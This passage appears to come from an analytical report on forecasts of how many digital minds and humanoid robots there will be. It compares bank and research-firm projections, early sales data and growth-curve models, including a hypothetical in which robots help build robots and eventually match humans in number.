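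This distorts a diffusion curve more for some uses than for others. A virtual friend needs a person who wants it, so the number of virtual friends still depends on how many people there are and how quickly they adopt the product. Virtual researchers have no such limit. A single laboratory could go from one to 100,000 within a week if it could pay for the computing, and a curve fitted to the number of laboratories would not show this increase. Shiller's model also leaves out systems that might copy themselves without any customer asking, although he notes that this could lead to very large numbers.

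Copying also makes it unclear what to count. A companion service might run a single AI model for 40 million users, each of whom has three characters and talks to them for six hours a week. One copy of the model could hold a hundred conversations at once.

| What a forecaster counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Copies of the model running at an average moment | 14,000 |
| Conversations under way at an average moment | 1.4 million |
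| Users | 40 million |
| Characters | 120 million |

Users are the right unit for an adoption curve, and conversations determine how many chips the service needs. Shiller would count the characters, provided that they qualify as minds. But if every user added a fourth character and talked no more than before, the population of characters would grow by a third, to 160 million, without any new customers or chips. A forecast of "billions of digital minds" could therefore come true with little change in the world.

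Characters also don't wear out as cars do. A user might try ten before settling on one, and the other nine could stay on a server for years. Shiller sensibly leaves out systems that nobody really uses, but this requires deciding how much use is enough. For virtual pets, he counts only the licences sold in a given year because he expects most owners to lose interest soon afterwards. On the other hand, a company that shuts down its model can remove all 120 million characters in an afternoon. If it replaces the model but keeps the characters' names and memories, it is debatable whether the old characters have survived.

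### The assumptions against recent use

Shiller submitted his study in December 2025, so his settings could not reflect data from 2026. Generative AI use has kept growing since then, reaching about three in five Americans aged 18 to 64 by mid-2026. This growth supports his view that software of this kind can reach people quickly. It is weaker evidence of how many digital minds there will be, because most of these people may be using a tool without a lasting character or goals of its own.

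The share of systems that qualify as humanlike matters more than the number of people using AI. If, for example, a billion people used chatbots in 2030, Shiller's median total of 4.8 million would mean that only about one in 200 had a qualifying system. Raising that share to one in 20 would give 50 million, even if chatbots spread no faster.

Shiller cites Replika and Character.AI, companion services that claim to have attracted millions of users. His median forecast for virtual friends in 2030 is only 437,000, because he thinks most of the services' characters are still too forgetful and inconsistent to count as digital minds. A forecaster who did count them would conclude that the 2030 figure had already been passed. A single software update that improved memory could also turn millions of existing characters into digital minds, raising the count without any new adoption.

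The number of humanlike software systems can also fall, as the withdrawal of humanlike custom agents in China suggests. Shiller lists social or legal prohibitions on overly social AI among the main uncertainties. His model includes the chance that some products never launch, but it has no setting for a product that spreads and is then banned.

The evidence is weaker still for virtual employees. Some companies hold back their AI agents because the agents' work is hard to check. That fits Shiller's expectation that adoption will be slow in some areas, but it doesn't show whether the agents firms adopt will have anything like a personality. A company that wants its agents to be easy to check may well prefer agents without one.

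## Forecasts of how many humanoid robots there will be

Banks and research firms usually forecast the number of humanoid robots by starting from the number of jobs and homes that might use one. Their forecasts range from tens of thousands of robots sold in a year to billions in use.

Among the banks, Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts slightly more than 1 billion humanoids in use by 2050, and Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts 3 billion by 2060. Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) has the highest number, 4 billion, but it counts moving AI robots of any shape, including cleaning machines and self-driving vehicles. The market research firm Interact Analysis forecasts yearly sales in RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots*. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), from the consultancy Roland Berger, also forecasts yearly sales.

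| Forecaster | What is counted | Year | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Humanoids in use | 2050 | about 1 billion | Jobs judged suitable, plus household adoption by income |
| Bank of America Institute | Humanoids in use | 2060 | 3 billion | Share of workers replaced, plus robots per household |
| Citi | AI robots of all kinds in use | 2050 | 4 billion | The bank's own model, by type of robot |
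| Interact Analysis | Humanoids shipped that year | 2032 | just over 40,000 | Jobs judged suitable, cut down for barriers to adoption |
| Roland Berger | Humanoids sold that year | 2050 | 100 to 200 million | Unit costs, demand and the growth of other industries |

In Citi Institute's podcast *The Rise of AI Robots*, the host describes 4 billion AI robots as twelve times the present number, so Citi must count about 330 million in use today. Hardly any of those can be humanoids. Citi's video *The Rise of AI Robots – Humanoids are Coming for You* (2024) forecasts almost 650 million humanoids by 2050, well below Morgan Stanley's figure. The Swiss bank UBS also has a model, but its *Is the world ready for 1bn robots?* refers readers to a full report that only clients can open.

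### How Bank of America gets to 3 billion

Bank of America's main assumptions appear in Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025). Humanoids replace 20 percent of workers in industry and 50 percent in services. One robot does the work of 2.5 people in industry and 1.5 in services, and households own 0.7 robots each on average. Put together, the assumptions give

robots = 0.2 × industrial workers/2.5 + 0.5 × service workers/1.5 + 0.7 × households

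The bank doesn't give the numbers of workers and households, but they can be calculated from its total and its split of the robots between uses. The 2025 edition puts 65 percent of the robots in services, 32 percent in homes and 3 percent in industry. This would require 5.9 billion service workers, but Morgan Stanley's *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy* (2025) puts the number of workers of every kind in the world at about 4 billion. The labels for services and homes are almost certainly swapped. With 65 percent of the robots in homes, the formula gives 2.8 billion households, 2.9 billion service workers and 1.1 billion industrial workers, which is believable for 2060. The Star's *Three billion humanoid robots in service worldwide by 2060?* (2025) also reported that the bank expected most of the robots to be in homes, and the 2026 edition puts 62 percent there.

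The forecast therefore depends most on the number of robots per home. Halving that number to 0.35 lowers the forecast by nearly a billion robots, while halving the share of service workers replaced lowers it by about half a billion. Industrial robots account for only 90 million of the total.

The bank compares its total with totals for earlier products, but only to show that the number is reasonable. Three billion humanoids would be about 0.3 per person, against 0.2 passenger cars and 0.9 smartphones today. The comparison does not cover how quickly each product spread. Cars took more than a century to reach 0.2 per person, and the bank expects humanoids to pass that level within 35 years.

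In a separate forecast, the bank expects yearly sales to reach 10 million in 2035. Its sales figures for 2024 to 2035 add up to 29 million robots, yet it expects 300 million to be in use by 2040. Even if no robot wore out, reaching 300 million would require sales to keep growing by about 63 percent a year after 2035, to 115 million in 2040. Roland Berger's baseline scenario has only 30 million sales in 2040.

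Lower costs are supposed to make this growth possible. The bank estimates that the parts of a humanoid built in China cost $35,000 in 2025 and expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. If its sales forecast is right, the total number built will double about seven times in those five years, so each doubling would cut costs by 10 percent. Duboz and colleagues assumed a 20 percent cut per doubling for automated cars. The bank's cost forecast is therefore cautious if the robots sell as expected, but if they don't, there is much less reason to expect costs to fall.

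### How Morgan Stanley gets to 1 billion

In *Almost Human* (2024), the Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas describes how the bank modeled 831 job classifications and surveyed 40 sectors to estimate how much of the work in American jobs humanoids could take over, and when. The bank forecast 40,000 humanoids in the United States by 2030, 8 million by 2040 and 63 million by 2050. Its *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?* (2024) adds that 63 million robots could affect 40 percent of employees, and as many as 70 percent of jobs in construction. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so that is about one robot for each affected worker. At Bank of America's ratio for services, 1.5 workers per robot, 42 million robots would be enough.

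The forecast follows an S-curve. In the American series that Zaccone and colleagues reproduce, the stock grows fastest between 2046 and 2048, when it rises from 38.5 million to 51.6 million. It would level off at about 90 million if the curve were logistic, or about 120 million if it were a Gompertz curve. The bank had no sales record to fit, so the familiar shape doesn't make the forecast a measurement.

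In 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for the number of humanoids in the United States in 2050 to 77.7 million. The increase matches the 15 million household robots in the new forecast, so the bank seems to have added these without changing its estimate for jobs. It expects 3 percent of households earning $50,000 to $75,000 to own a humanoid, rising to 33 percent of those earning more than $200,000, with one robot per household. The Chinese figures are harder to follow, because 4 million robots in 3 percent of households would imply 133 million households, and China has more than three times as many.

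These shares depend on price. Morgan Stanley expects a humanoid in a rich country to cost $150,000 in 2028 and $50,000 in 2050, down from about $200,000 in 2024. Some already cost far less. Lichtenberg lists the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, at $13,500, and a household robot from the Norwegian company 1X at $499 a month to rent. But the price of a small robot with few skills is a poor guide to the price of one that can run a household.

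The two banks disagree mainly about how many humanoids there will be in homes. Morgan Stanley forecasts 930 million at work in 2050, and Bank of America forecasts about 1.1 billion outside the home in 2060, which is close given the extra ten years. For homes, Morgan Stanley forecasts 80 million and Bank of America nearly 1.9 billion. This difference accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between their totals of 1 billion and 3 billion.

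Sales records can't yet show which figure is more accurate. *The Rise of Androids Among Human Populations* (Joseph Chamie, IPS, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of the G7 countries in which 60 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with androids and preferred them not to look human. This slightly favours the lower figure, though few respondents can have lived with an android.

### Why Interact Analysis expects so few

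Interact Analysis also starts its forecast with jobs. It estimates that humanoids could directly replace 27 percent of the 15 million full-time workers in American manufacturing, or about 4 million people. Across factories, warehouses, services and homes worldwide, it puts potential sales at 25 million robots a year. But it expects actual sales in 2032 to be less than 0.2 percent of that potential, because of safety rules, clumsy hands, low productivity, short battery life and high prices.

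Bank of America expects sales of 2.7 million in the same year, nearly 70 times as many. Knowing that humanoids could do many jobs therefore does little to narrow the forecasts for the early 2030s. Bank of America expects 4.5 million humanoids to be sold in 2033 alone, more than the roughly 4 million industrial robots now installed worldwide, according to Citi.

### What the forecasters stand to gain

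Banks earn money when investors trade shares and companies raise capital, so they benefit from interest in a new industry. Morgan Stanley published a list of 100 companies connected with humanoids, although Robotics and Automation News (2025) noted that the bank did not predict which would succeed. In a podcast about the forecast, Jonas warned of "false precision", and his colleague Sheng Zhong told investors that it was "not too early to invest". Citi's podcast featured a member of its investment banking division, who described a conference where about 30 companies presented and about 50 investors attended. Roland Berger advises companies on how to position themselves in the market it forecasts.

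Interact Analysis also sells research on the humanoid market, but it warns that the hype around humanoids will probably collapse. It compares humanoids with the rapid delivery companies that attracted €5.5 billion in 2021. Most of those companies have since gone bankrupt or lost much of their value.

Several banks agree that humanoids will be a huge market, but their agreement is weak evidence because they share an interest in saying so. That interest doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, and it doesn't fully explain them. Morgan Stanley had as much reason as Bank of America to predict a robot in most homes, but it did not predict one.

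### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Zaccone and colleagues point out that no one has a census-quality count of general-purpose humanoids over time. Most of the recent figures are estimates by the same companies that make the forecasts.

| What is counted | Year | Number |
|---|---|---|
| World sales, Bank of America Institute | 2024 | 3,000 |
| World sales, estimate, Bank of America Institute | 2025 | 20,000 |
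| Androids in existence, IPS | 2025 | about 10,000 |
| World sales, forecast, Bank of America Institute | 2026 | 90,000 |
| Chinese shipments, forecast, Morgan Stanley | 2026 | 50,000 |
| Deployments, Roland Berger | 2026 | "dozens rather than thousands" |

The Chinese figure comes from Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Morgan Stanley began the year with a forecast of 14,000, then raised it to 28,000 and again to 50,000 in June. Chamie's figure of 10,000 is the right order of magnitude, but it was probably too low by the end of 2025, since Bank of America's estimates add up to 23,000 sales over two years.

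Roland Berger's "dozens" is consistent with sales of 20,000 only if it counts something narrower than sales. According to UBS, most current models are for research and development, though a few early ones work in factories and warehouses. Others perform at live events, and in April 2025 Beijing held a half marathon for humanoids. Bank of America's sales figures don't separate a robot in a university laboratory from one that an employer uses to unload lorries. They also don't show how the bank counts robots that a manufacturer builds for its own factories, as Tesla does with Optimus.

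Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many humanoids do regular paid work. It could be a few dozen, or perhaps a good deal more if long trials and robots in their makers' own factories are included. Bank of America cites a Counterpoint Research forecast that 72 percent of installations in 2027 will be in logistics, car making and other manufacturing. If that is right, the mix of buyers will have changed quickly.

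The early data suggest that Interact Analysis's forecast is too low. If Chinese companies ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, sales will pass its figure for 2032 six years early, and the forecast could be right only if it used a narrower definition of a humanoid. Government support may explain part of the surge, since Interact Analysis mentions China's generous subsidies and tax incentives.

But these sales don't show whether employers want the robots. Suppose laboratories, schools and entertainers will never buy more than 300,000 humanoids in total. They could still buy every robot that Bank of America expects companies to sell up to the end of 2026, and most of those it expects them to sell in 2027. Sales would match the forecast into 2027, then stall soon afterwards if employers bought few.

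The data are even less useful for choosing between 1 billion and 3 billion. Morgan Stanley's forecast for one year in China rose 3.6-fold in six months, but that is less than two years' growth if sales double every year. Evidence on how long the robots last and whether employers buy more of them would help much more than another shipment total. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use, so some early customers will soon have to decide whether to pay for repairs.

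### A robot in every home

Forecasters have predicted household robots by analogy before. In *A Robot in Every Home*, a January 2007 article in *Scientific American*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates compared robotics with the computer business of 30 years earlier. He didn't say when every home would have a robot. If household robots had spread after 2007 as home computers did after 1977, about 8 percent of American homes would have had one by 2014, and half would have one by 2030.

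Widespread household ownership of humanoid robots is far off. Bank of America's optimistic forecasts add up to 2.9 million sales worldwide by the end of 2030. If every robot went to a different American home, about 2 percent of homes would have one.

Gates expected home robots to be specialised and to look little like the two-legged machines of science fiction. Robot vacuum cleaners, which did find buyers, fit that description well. His analogy fails for a general-purpose household robot because people could already buy a working personal computer in 1977, while no equivalent robot existed in 2007.

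Gates reported that South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. This did not happen, and in 2024 companies sold only about 3,000 humanoids worldwide. South Korea did adopt robots on a large scale, but in its factories. Government support and a population used to new technology were evidently not enough to produce a useful household robot by the chosen year.

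### Counting androids as a population

The demographer Chamie proposes treating androids as a population alongside the human one, and his 2025 article compares the two. He gives about 6.2 billion people and practically no androids at the start of the century, and 8.2 billion people and about 10,000 androids in 2025. For 2050 he gives 9.2 billion people and 1 billion androids, or about one android for every nine people. His human figure for 2050 looks too low, since Zaccone and colleagues, who use the United Nations' median projection, give 9.66 billion.

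According to Zaccone and colleagues, Chamie first developed the idea in connection with ageing societies. Many countries have too few young workers and are reluctant to accept immigrants, so he expects governments and companies to turn increasingly to AI and robots. Planners who count only such a country's people could misjudge how much work it can do.

Demographic bookkeeping also brings out something that sales forecasts hide. A population changes through births, deaths and migration, and for robots the equivalents are production, scrapping and trade. For the world as a whole, trade cancels out:

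robots next year = robots this year + robots built − robots scrapped

Forecasts that agree on annual sales can still differ on how many humanoids will be in use, because the total also depends on how long each robot lasts. If factories built 100 million a year, the rate in Roland Berger's baseline for 2050, the population would level off at 500 million if each robot lasted five years and at 1 billion if each lasted ten.

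The comparison with people has limits. A census counts everyone, whether or not they work. For Chamie's purpose, hours of useful work would be a better measure than the number of robots, because a humanoid standing in a showroom does not relieve a labor shortage. Androids also have no natural age structure, since a software update can give an old robot the skills of a new one overnight.

Chamie's figure of 1 billion humanoid robots in 2050 also comes from Morgan Stanley. The table in his article credits its numbers to the United Nations and Morgan Stanley, and the United Nations numbers are for the human population. Zaccone and colleagues present Chamie's figure and Morgan Stanley's as independent, and they use 1 billion as the 2050 endpoint of their own model.

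## When humanoid robots could equal humans in number

If Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion humanoids in 2050 comes true, there will still be nearly ten people for every robot. In November 2026, Zaccone and colleagues published a model of what it would take to close that gap. On their main curve, robots don't equal people in number this century. Parity by 2100 requires an extra source of growth, which they model as robots helping to make more robots.

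### How large the gap is

For the human population, Zaccone and colleagues use the United Nations' median projection, which rises from 8.23 billion people in 2025 to 9.66 billion in 2050. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly, to 10.2 billion by the end of the century. The robot projection starts from Chamie's figure of 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and reaches the bank's figure of 1 billion in 2050.

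Let A be the number of robots, H the number of people, and g_A and g_H their proportional growth rates. The logarithm of the ratio A/H then rises by g_A − g_H per year. At parity the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the accumulated difference in growth rates must cancel the initial gap:

∫(g_A − g_H) dt = ln(H₀/A₀) = ln(8.23 billion/10,000) = 13.62

This condition holds for any pair of growth curves. If the robot population's growth rate exceeds the human population's by 0.5 per year, parity takes 27 years, compared with 272 years if the difference is 0.05.

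For parity in 2050, the continuous growth rate of robots must exceed that of humans by an average of 13.62/25, or 0.545 a year. The human population grows by about 0.006 a year, so robots need a rate of 0.551. Because exp(0.551) is 1.735, their number must rise by 73.5 percent a year for 25 years. The table shows the same calculation for other starting counts.

| Robots in 2025 | Initial gap (logarithm) | Yearly growth needed for parity in 2050 |
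|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.92 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 13.62 | 73.5% |
| 100,000 | 11.32 | 58% |

Nobody knows the exact starting count. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), while IDC, another research firm, put the figure at about 18,000, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). If 20,000 humanoids were in use that year, the required growth would fall only to 69 percent a year. At 73.5 percent annual growth, starting with ten times as many robots would bring parity only about four years sooner.

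The future human population is better known than the future number of robots. The United Nations' population projection for 2100 is 6 percent lower than the one it made a decade earlier, which changes the gap by only about 0.06 out of 13.62.

Parity in 2050 requires the number of humanoid robots in use to grow nearly a millionfold, or by 73.5 percent a year for 25 years. That rate isn't extraordinary for a young product. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that yearly humanoid shipments will grow by nearly 95 percent a year until 2030. But if the number in use grew that fast for five years, it would multiply by 28, and it would still have to grow by 69 percent a year for the next 20 years.

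What counts as a robot can affect a forecast more than the growth rate does. Cafolla (2018), in *Robots will outnumber humans and be emotionally intelligent by 2048*, reported futurologist Ian Pearson's forecast of 9.4 billion robots by 2048. Pearson started from about 57 million robots and assumed that production would grow by 20 percent a year. A starting count of 10,000 humanoids in 2018, growing by 20 percent a year, would not reach 9.4 billion until about 2093.

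### The growth curve

To get from 10,000 robots to a billion, Zaccone and colleagues use this equation, where a is the number of robots in billions:

da/dt = (q + ra) exp(−k a^γ)

The first term, q, is a steady flow of about 10,500 robots a year, regardless of how many are already in use. Like the innovators in the Bass model, it lets growth start from zero. The second term, ra, represents the growth of the surrounding industry, as suppliers, factories and demand expand with the number of robots. At first it adds robots equal to 65 percent of the existing stock each year. Although this term is proportional to the number of robots, people still run the production.

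The exponential factor slows growth as robots accumulate, but the curve has no ceiling. The factor is close to 1 at the start, 0.89 at 10 million robots, 0.62 at 100 million and 0.15 at a billion. Because the fitted exponent γ (0.59) is below 1, the slowdown spreads over the whole period instead of coming abruptly near the end.

The equation adapts one that Trachenko and Zaccone developed to describe how glass and similar materials slowly relax. Reversing the sign makes it describe growth instead of decay. Zaccone and colleagues also fit a version of it to the human population, and it matches the United Nations figures up to 2050 to within 13 million people. That version cannot show a population decline, so for later years they take the human numbers directly from the United Nations.

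They had no global series to fit for the years between 2025 and 2050, so they scaled up Morgan Stanley's scenario for the United States. That scenario has a figure for every second year from 2030 to 2050, and they multiplied each one by about 16 so that the 2050 figure equals a billion. The bank's 40,000 humanoids in the United States in 2030 become 638,000 worldwide. With the 2025 count added, the series has twelve points.

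The scaling assumes that the American share of the world's humanoids never changes. This assumption seems to introduce little error, at least for 2035. The fitted curve gives 13.1 million robots that year, and OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* reports the bank's own global figure as 13 million. Because both numbers come from the same bank, the match supports the scaling but not the forecast itself.

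Extending the curve beyond 2050 with the same parameters gives 3.96 billion robots in 2100, when the United Nations expects 10.19 billion people, or about 39 robots for every 100 people. The number of robots grows by about 10 percent a year in 2050, but growth falls below 1 percent a year by 2100. If the human population then stayed at around 10 billion, robots would take roughly another 600 years to match it on the same curve.

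### Four curves through one forecast

Zaccone and colleagues compared their curve with the standard ones, forcing each to pass through 10,000 robots in 2025 and a billion in 2050. They measured how far each curve missed the twelve points on a logarithmic scale, so that a given percentage error counts equally in 2030 and 2048. They report only these errors. The last column shows each curve continued past 2050, using its best fit to the same points.

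| Curve | Log error | Typical miss | After 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.98 | Factor of 7 | Parity in about 2055 |
| Logistic | 0.47 | 59% | Levels off just above 1 billion |
| Gompertz | 0.19 | 21% | Levels off at 6 to 7 billion |
| Zaccone and colleagues | 0.03 | 3% | 3.96 billion in 2100, still growing |

Their curve fits best by a wide margin, but it also has the most adjustable parameters. It has three once the endpoints are fixed, while the logistic and Gompertz curves have one each and the exponential has none. They therefore compared the curves using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and theirs still came first.

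But eleven of the twelve points come from one bank's scenario, which already follows a smooth S-curve, and a flexible equation can usually fit a smooth curve closely. The small error therefore shows that the equation matches a forecast, not observed adoption. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is "not evidence of predictive accuracy for future global deployments".

How well a curve fits the twelve points is an even weaker guide to the years after 2050, where the points stop. The Gompertz curve misses them by only about a fifth on average, yet it gives roughly 6 billion robots in 2100, about 50% more than the better-fitting curve. Only the exponential curve, which fits worst, reaches parity with the human population.

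### How the first sales compare

Morgan Stanley has also raised the forecast behind the curve. The twelve points use its older American scenario, which had 63 million robots in 2050, while the newer one has 77.7 million. The bank's near-term forecasts have risen much more in percentage terms. The Next Web (2026) reports that the bank now expects Chinese companies to ship 446,000 humanoids a year by 2030, up from 262,000.

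Zaccone and colleagues' curve reaches only 626,000 robots in use worldwide in 2030. IDC now forecasts more than 750,000 shipments in that year alone, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). IDC's April forecast was 510,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. Together with IDC's figure for 2025, these counts imply about 38,000 shipments between the middle of 2025 and the middle of 2026, while the curve adds only about 24,000 robots in its first year.

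The model's definition covers only general-purpose robots in use, which may exclude some of this excess. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent of the shipments in early 2026 were for entertainment, performance, data production or research.

Even if every shipped robot counts, strong early sales change the forecast for 2100 only slightly. If sales roughly double each year until they reach 750,000 in 2030, companies will have shipped about 1.5 million humanoids by then, which would put the world around a year and a half ahead of the curve. By 2100 the curve is so flat that an extra year and a half adds only about 50 million robots, or 1 percent. Strong early sales would bring parity much closer only if they were a sign that growth will slow less than the curve assumes. Morgan Stanley has not drawn that conclusion. In May 2026 it still forecast a billion humanoids in 2050, according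 to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

### Robots that help make robots

Zaccone and colleagues then consider a hypothetical second source of growth, in which humanoids do some of the work of producing more humanoids. No data exist to estimate it, and they didn't fit it to the twelve points. Taken alone, it follows this equation:

da/dt = a[b exp(sa) − d]

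Here b is the number of new robots per year that each existing robot's work makes possible. d is the share of robots that wear out or become obsolete each year, so the average service life is 1/d years. The feedback, s, describes how each robot's output changes as the number of robots grows. If s is 0.05, an extra billion robots raises each robot's output by about 5 percent. Feedback could be positive if robot-run factories benefit from scale, or negative if materials and energy run short.

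Whether this population grows depends on the ratio of production to retirement:

P = (b/d) exp(sa)

Without feedback, P is the average number of new robots that one robot helps produce during its service life, much like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If P is above 1, the robots more than replace themselves, but if it is below 1, their number shrinks unless people keep building more.

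If robots last ten years, each must contribute more than 0.1 new robots per year for the population to grow. If each contributes 0.13 and the feedback is −0.05, the population levels off at about 5.2 billion, where P falls to 1. It could then sustain itself indefinitely without ever equaling the number of humans. With positive feedback, a population whose robots each contribute slightly too little can still grow once it is large enough. If each contributes 0.09 per year and the feedback is 0.05, this happens above 2.1 billion robots.

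To find when parity could occur, Zaccone and colleagues add the second source to their main curve from 2050 onwards, as a yearly rate net of retirements. The table gives the rate needed for parity by 2100.

| Feedback, s | Net yearly rate needed |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 5.3% |
| −0.05 | 4.0% |
| 0 | 3.0% |
| +0.05 | 2.3% |
| +0.10 | 1.7% |

At a fixed rate of 4 percent, humanoid robots would equal humans in number in about 2083 with feedback of 0.05, in 2090 with neutral feedback, and around 2100 with feedback of −0.05.

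The 3 percent is in addition to the growth from human-run industry. The number of robots must grow by an average of 4.75 percent a year to get from 1 billion in 2050 to 10.19 billion in 2100, and the main curve alone averages 2.79 percent. The second source has to supply more than the difference of about 2 percentage points, because in the model every additional robot also slows conventional growth a little further.

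For a ten-year service life, Zaccone and colleagues add 10 percent for retirement to the 3 percent and conclude that each robot would have to contribute 0.13 new robots a year. This may count retirement twice, because the main curve describes growth in the number of robots in use, which should already exclude scrapped robots.

Parity in 2050 would require a much higher net rate. If robots began contributing in 2035, the rate would have to be 26.9 percent with neutral feedback or 20.5 percent with feedback of 0.10. A start in 2040 would raise the neutral figure to 33.1 percent. Zaccone and colleagues describe this case as a deliberately extreme stress test, not a forecast.

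### Which assumptions matter most

They also calculated how much each robot must contribute to production for parity by 2100 when five uncertain inputs vary at once. The 2025 count ranged from 1,000 to 100,000, the 2050 count from 300 million to 2 billion, the service life from 5 to 20 years and feedback from −0.10 to 0.10. The year in which robots start helping to make robots ranged from 2030 to 2050. They ran the calculation for 4,096 combinations, assuming that conventional production stops when robots take over.

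The median was 0.178 new robots per robot per year, and 95 percent of the combinations fell between 0.095 and 0.340. In the median case, production before feedback must be about twice retirement. Zaccone and colleagues chose broad ranges that don't represent probabilities, so the results show what parity would require but not how likely it is.

Service life had the strongest effect, because when robots wear out quickly, much of their output goes to replacing them. The starting year and the feedback came next. The 2025 count had the least influence, partly because the analysis sets the 2050 count separately. Once a forecaster assumes a billion robots in 2050, having 10,000 or 100,000 in 2025 makes little difference to the later decades.

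A later starting year makes parity harder in the stress test for 2050, as expected, but easier in the uncertainty analysis. In that analysis, human-run factories stop when robots take over, so a later start gives the factories more years to build up the stock of robots. A real industry is unlikely to close its factories at that point, so the result is weak evidence about whether an early or late start favours parity.

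### Equal numbers, equal output and self-sustaining production

Robots could match the output of human workers long before they equal people in number. If each robot did the work of four people, the billion robots projected for 2050 would match the output of the world's roughly 4 billion workers. If each did the work of one person, the main curve would not reach that point until about 2100. Zaccone and colleagues don't estimate when this would happen because there is too little evidence of how much a general-purpose humanoid produces over its lifetime.

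If each robot built 0.13 new robots per year with no feedback, robots would match the output of human-run production once there were about 760 million of them, less than a tenth of the human population. This comparison is rough because it sets gross production by robots against net growth from human-run industry. Conversely, people could in principle build 10 billion humanoids in ordinary factories, and robots would then equal humans in number without making any of their own parts.

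A single production rate also leaves out the many steps that self-sustaining production would involve. Robots would have to take over mining, energy, components, chips, assembly, software and transport, and a shortage in any one of these could hold up the rest. A robot that assembles other robots from chips made in human-run factories has automated only one of those steps. Zaccone and colleagues recommend that researchers record how many robots companies build and retire each year, how many hours the robots work, and what share of robot manufacturing the robots do.
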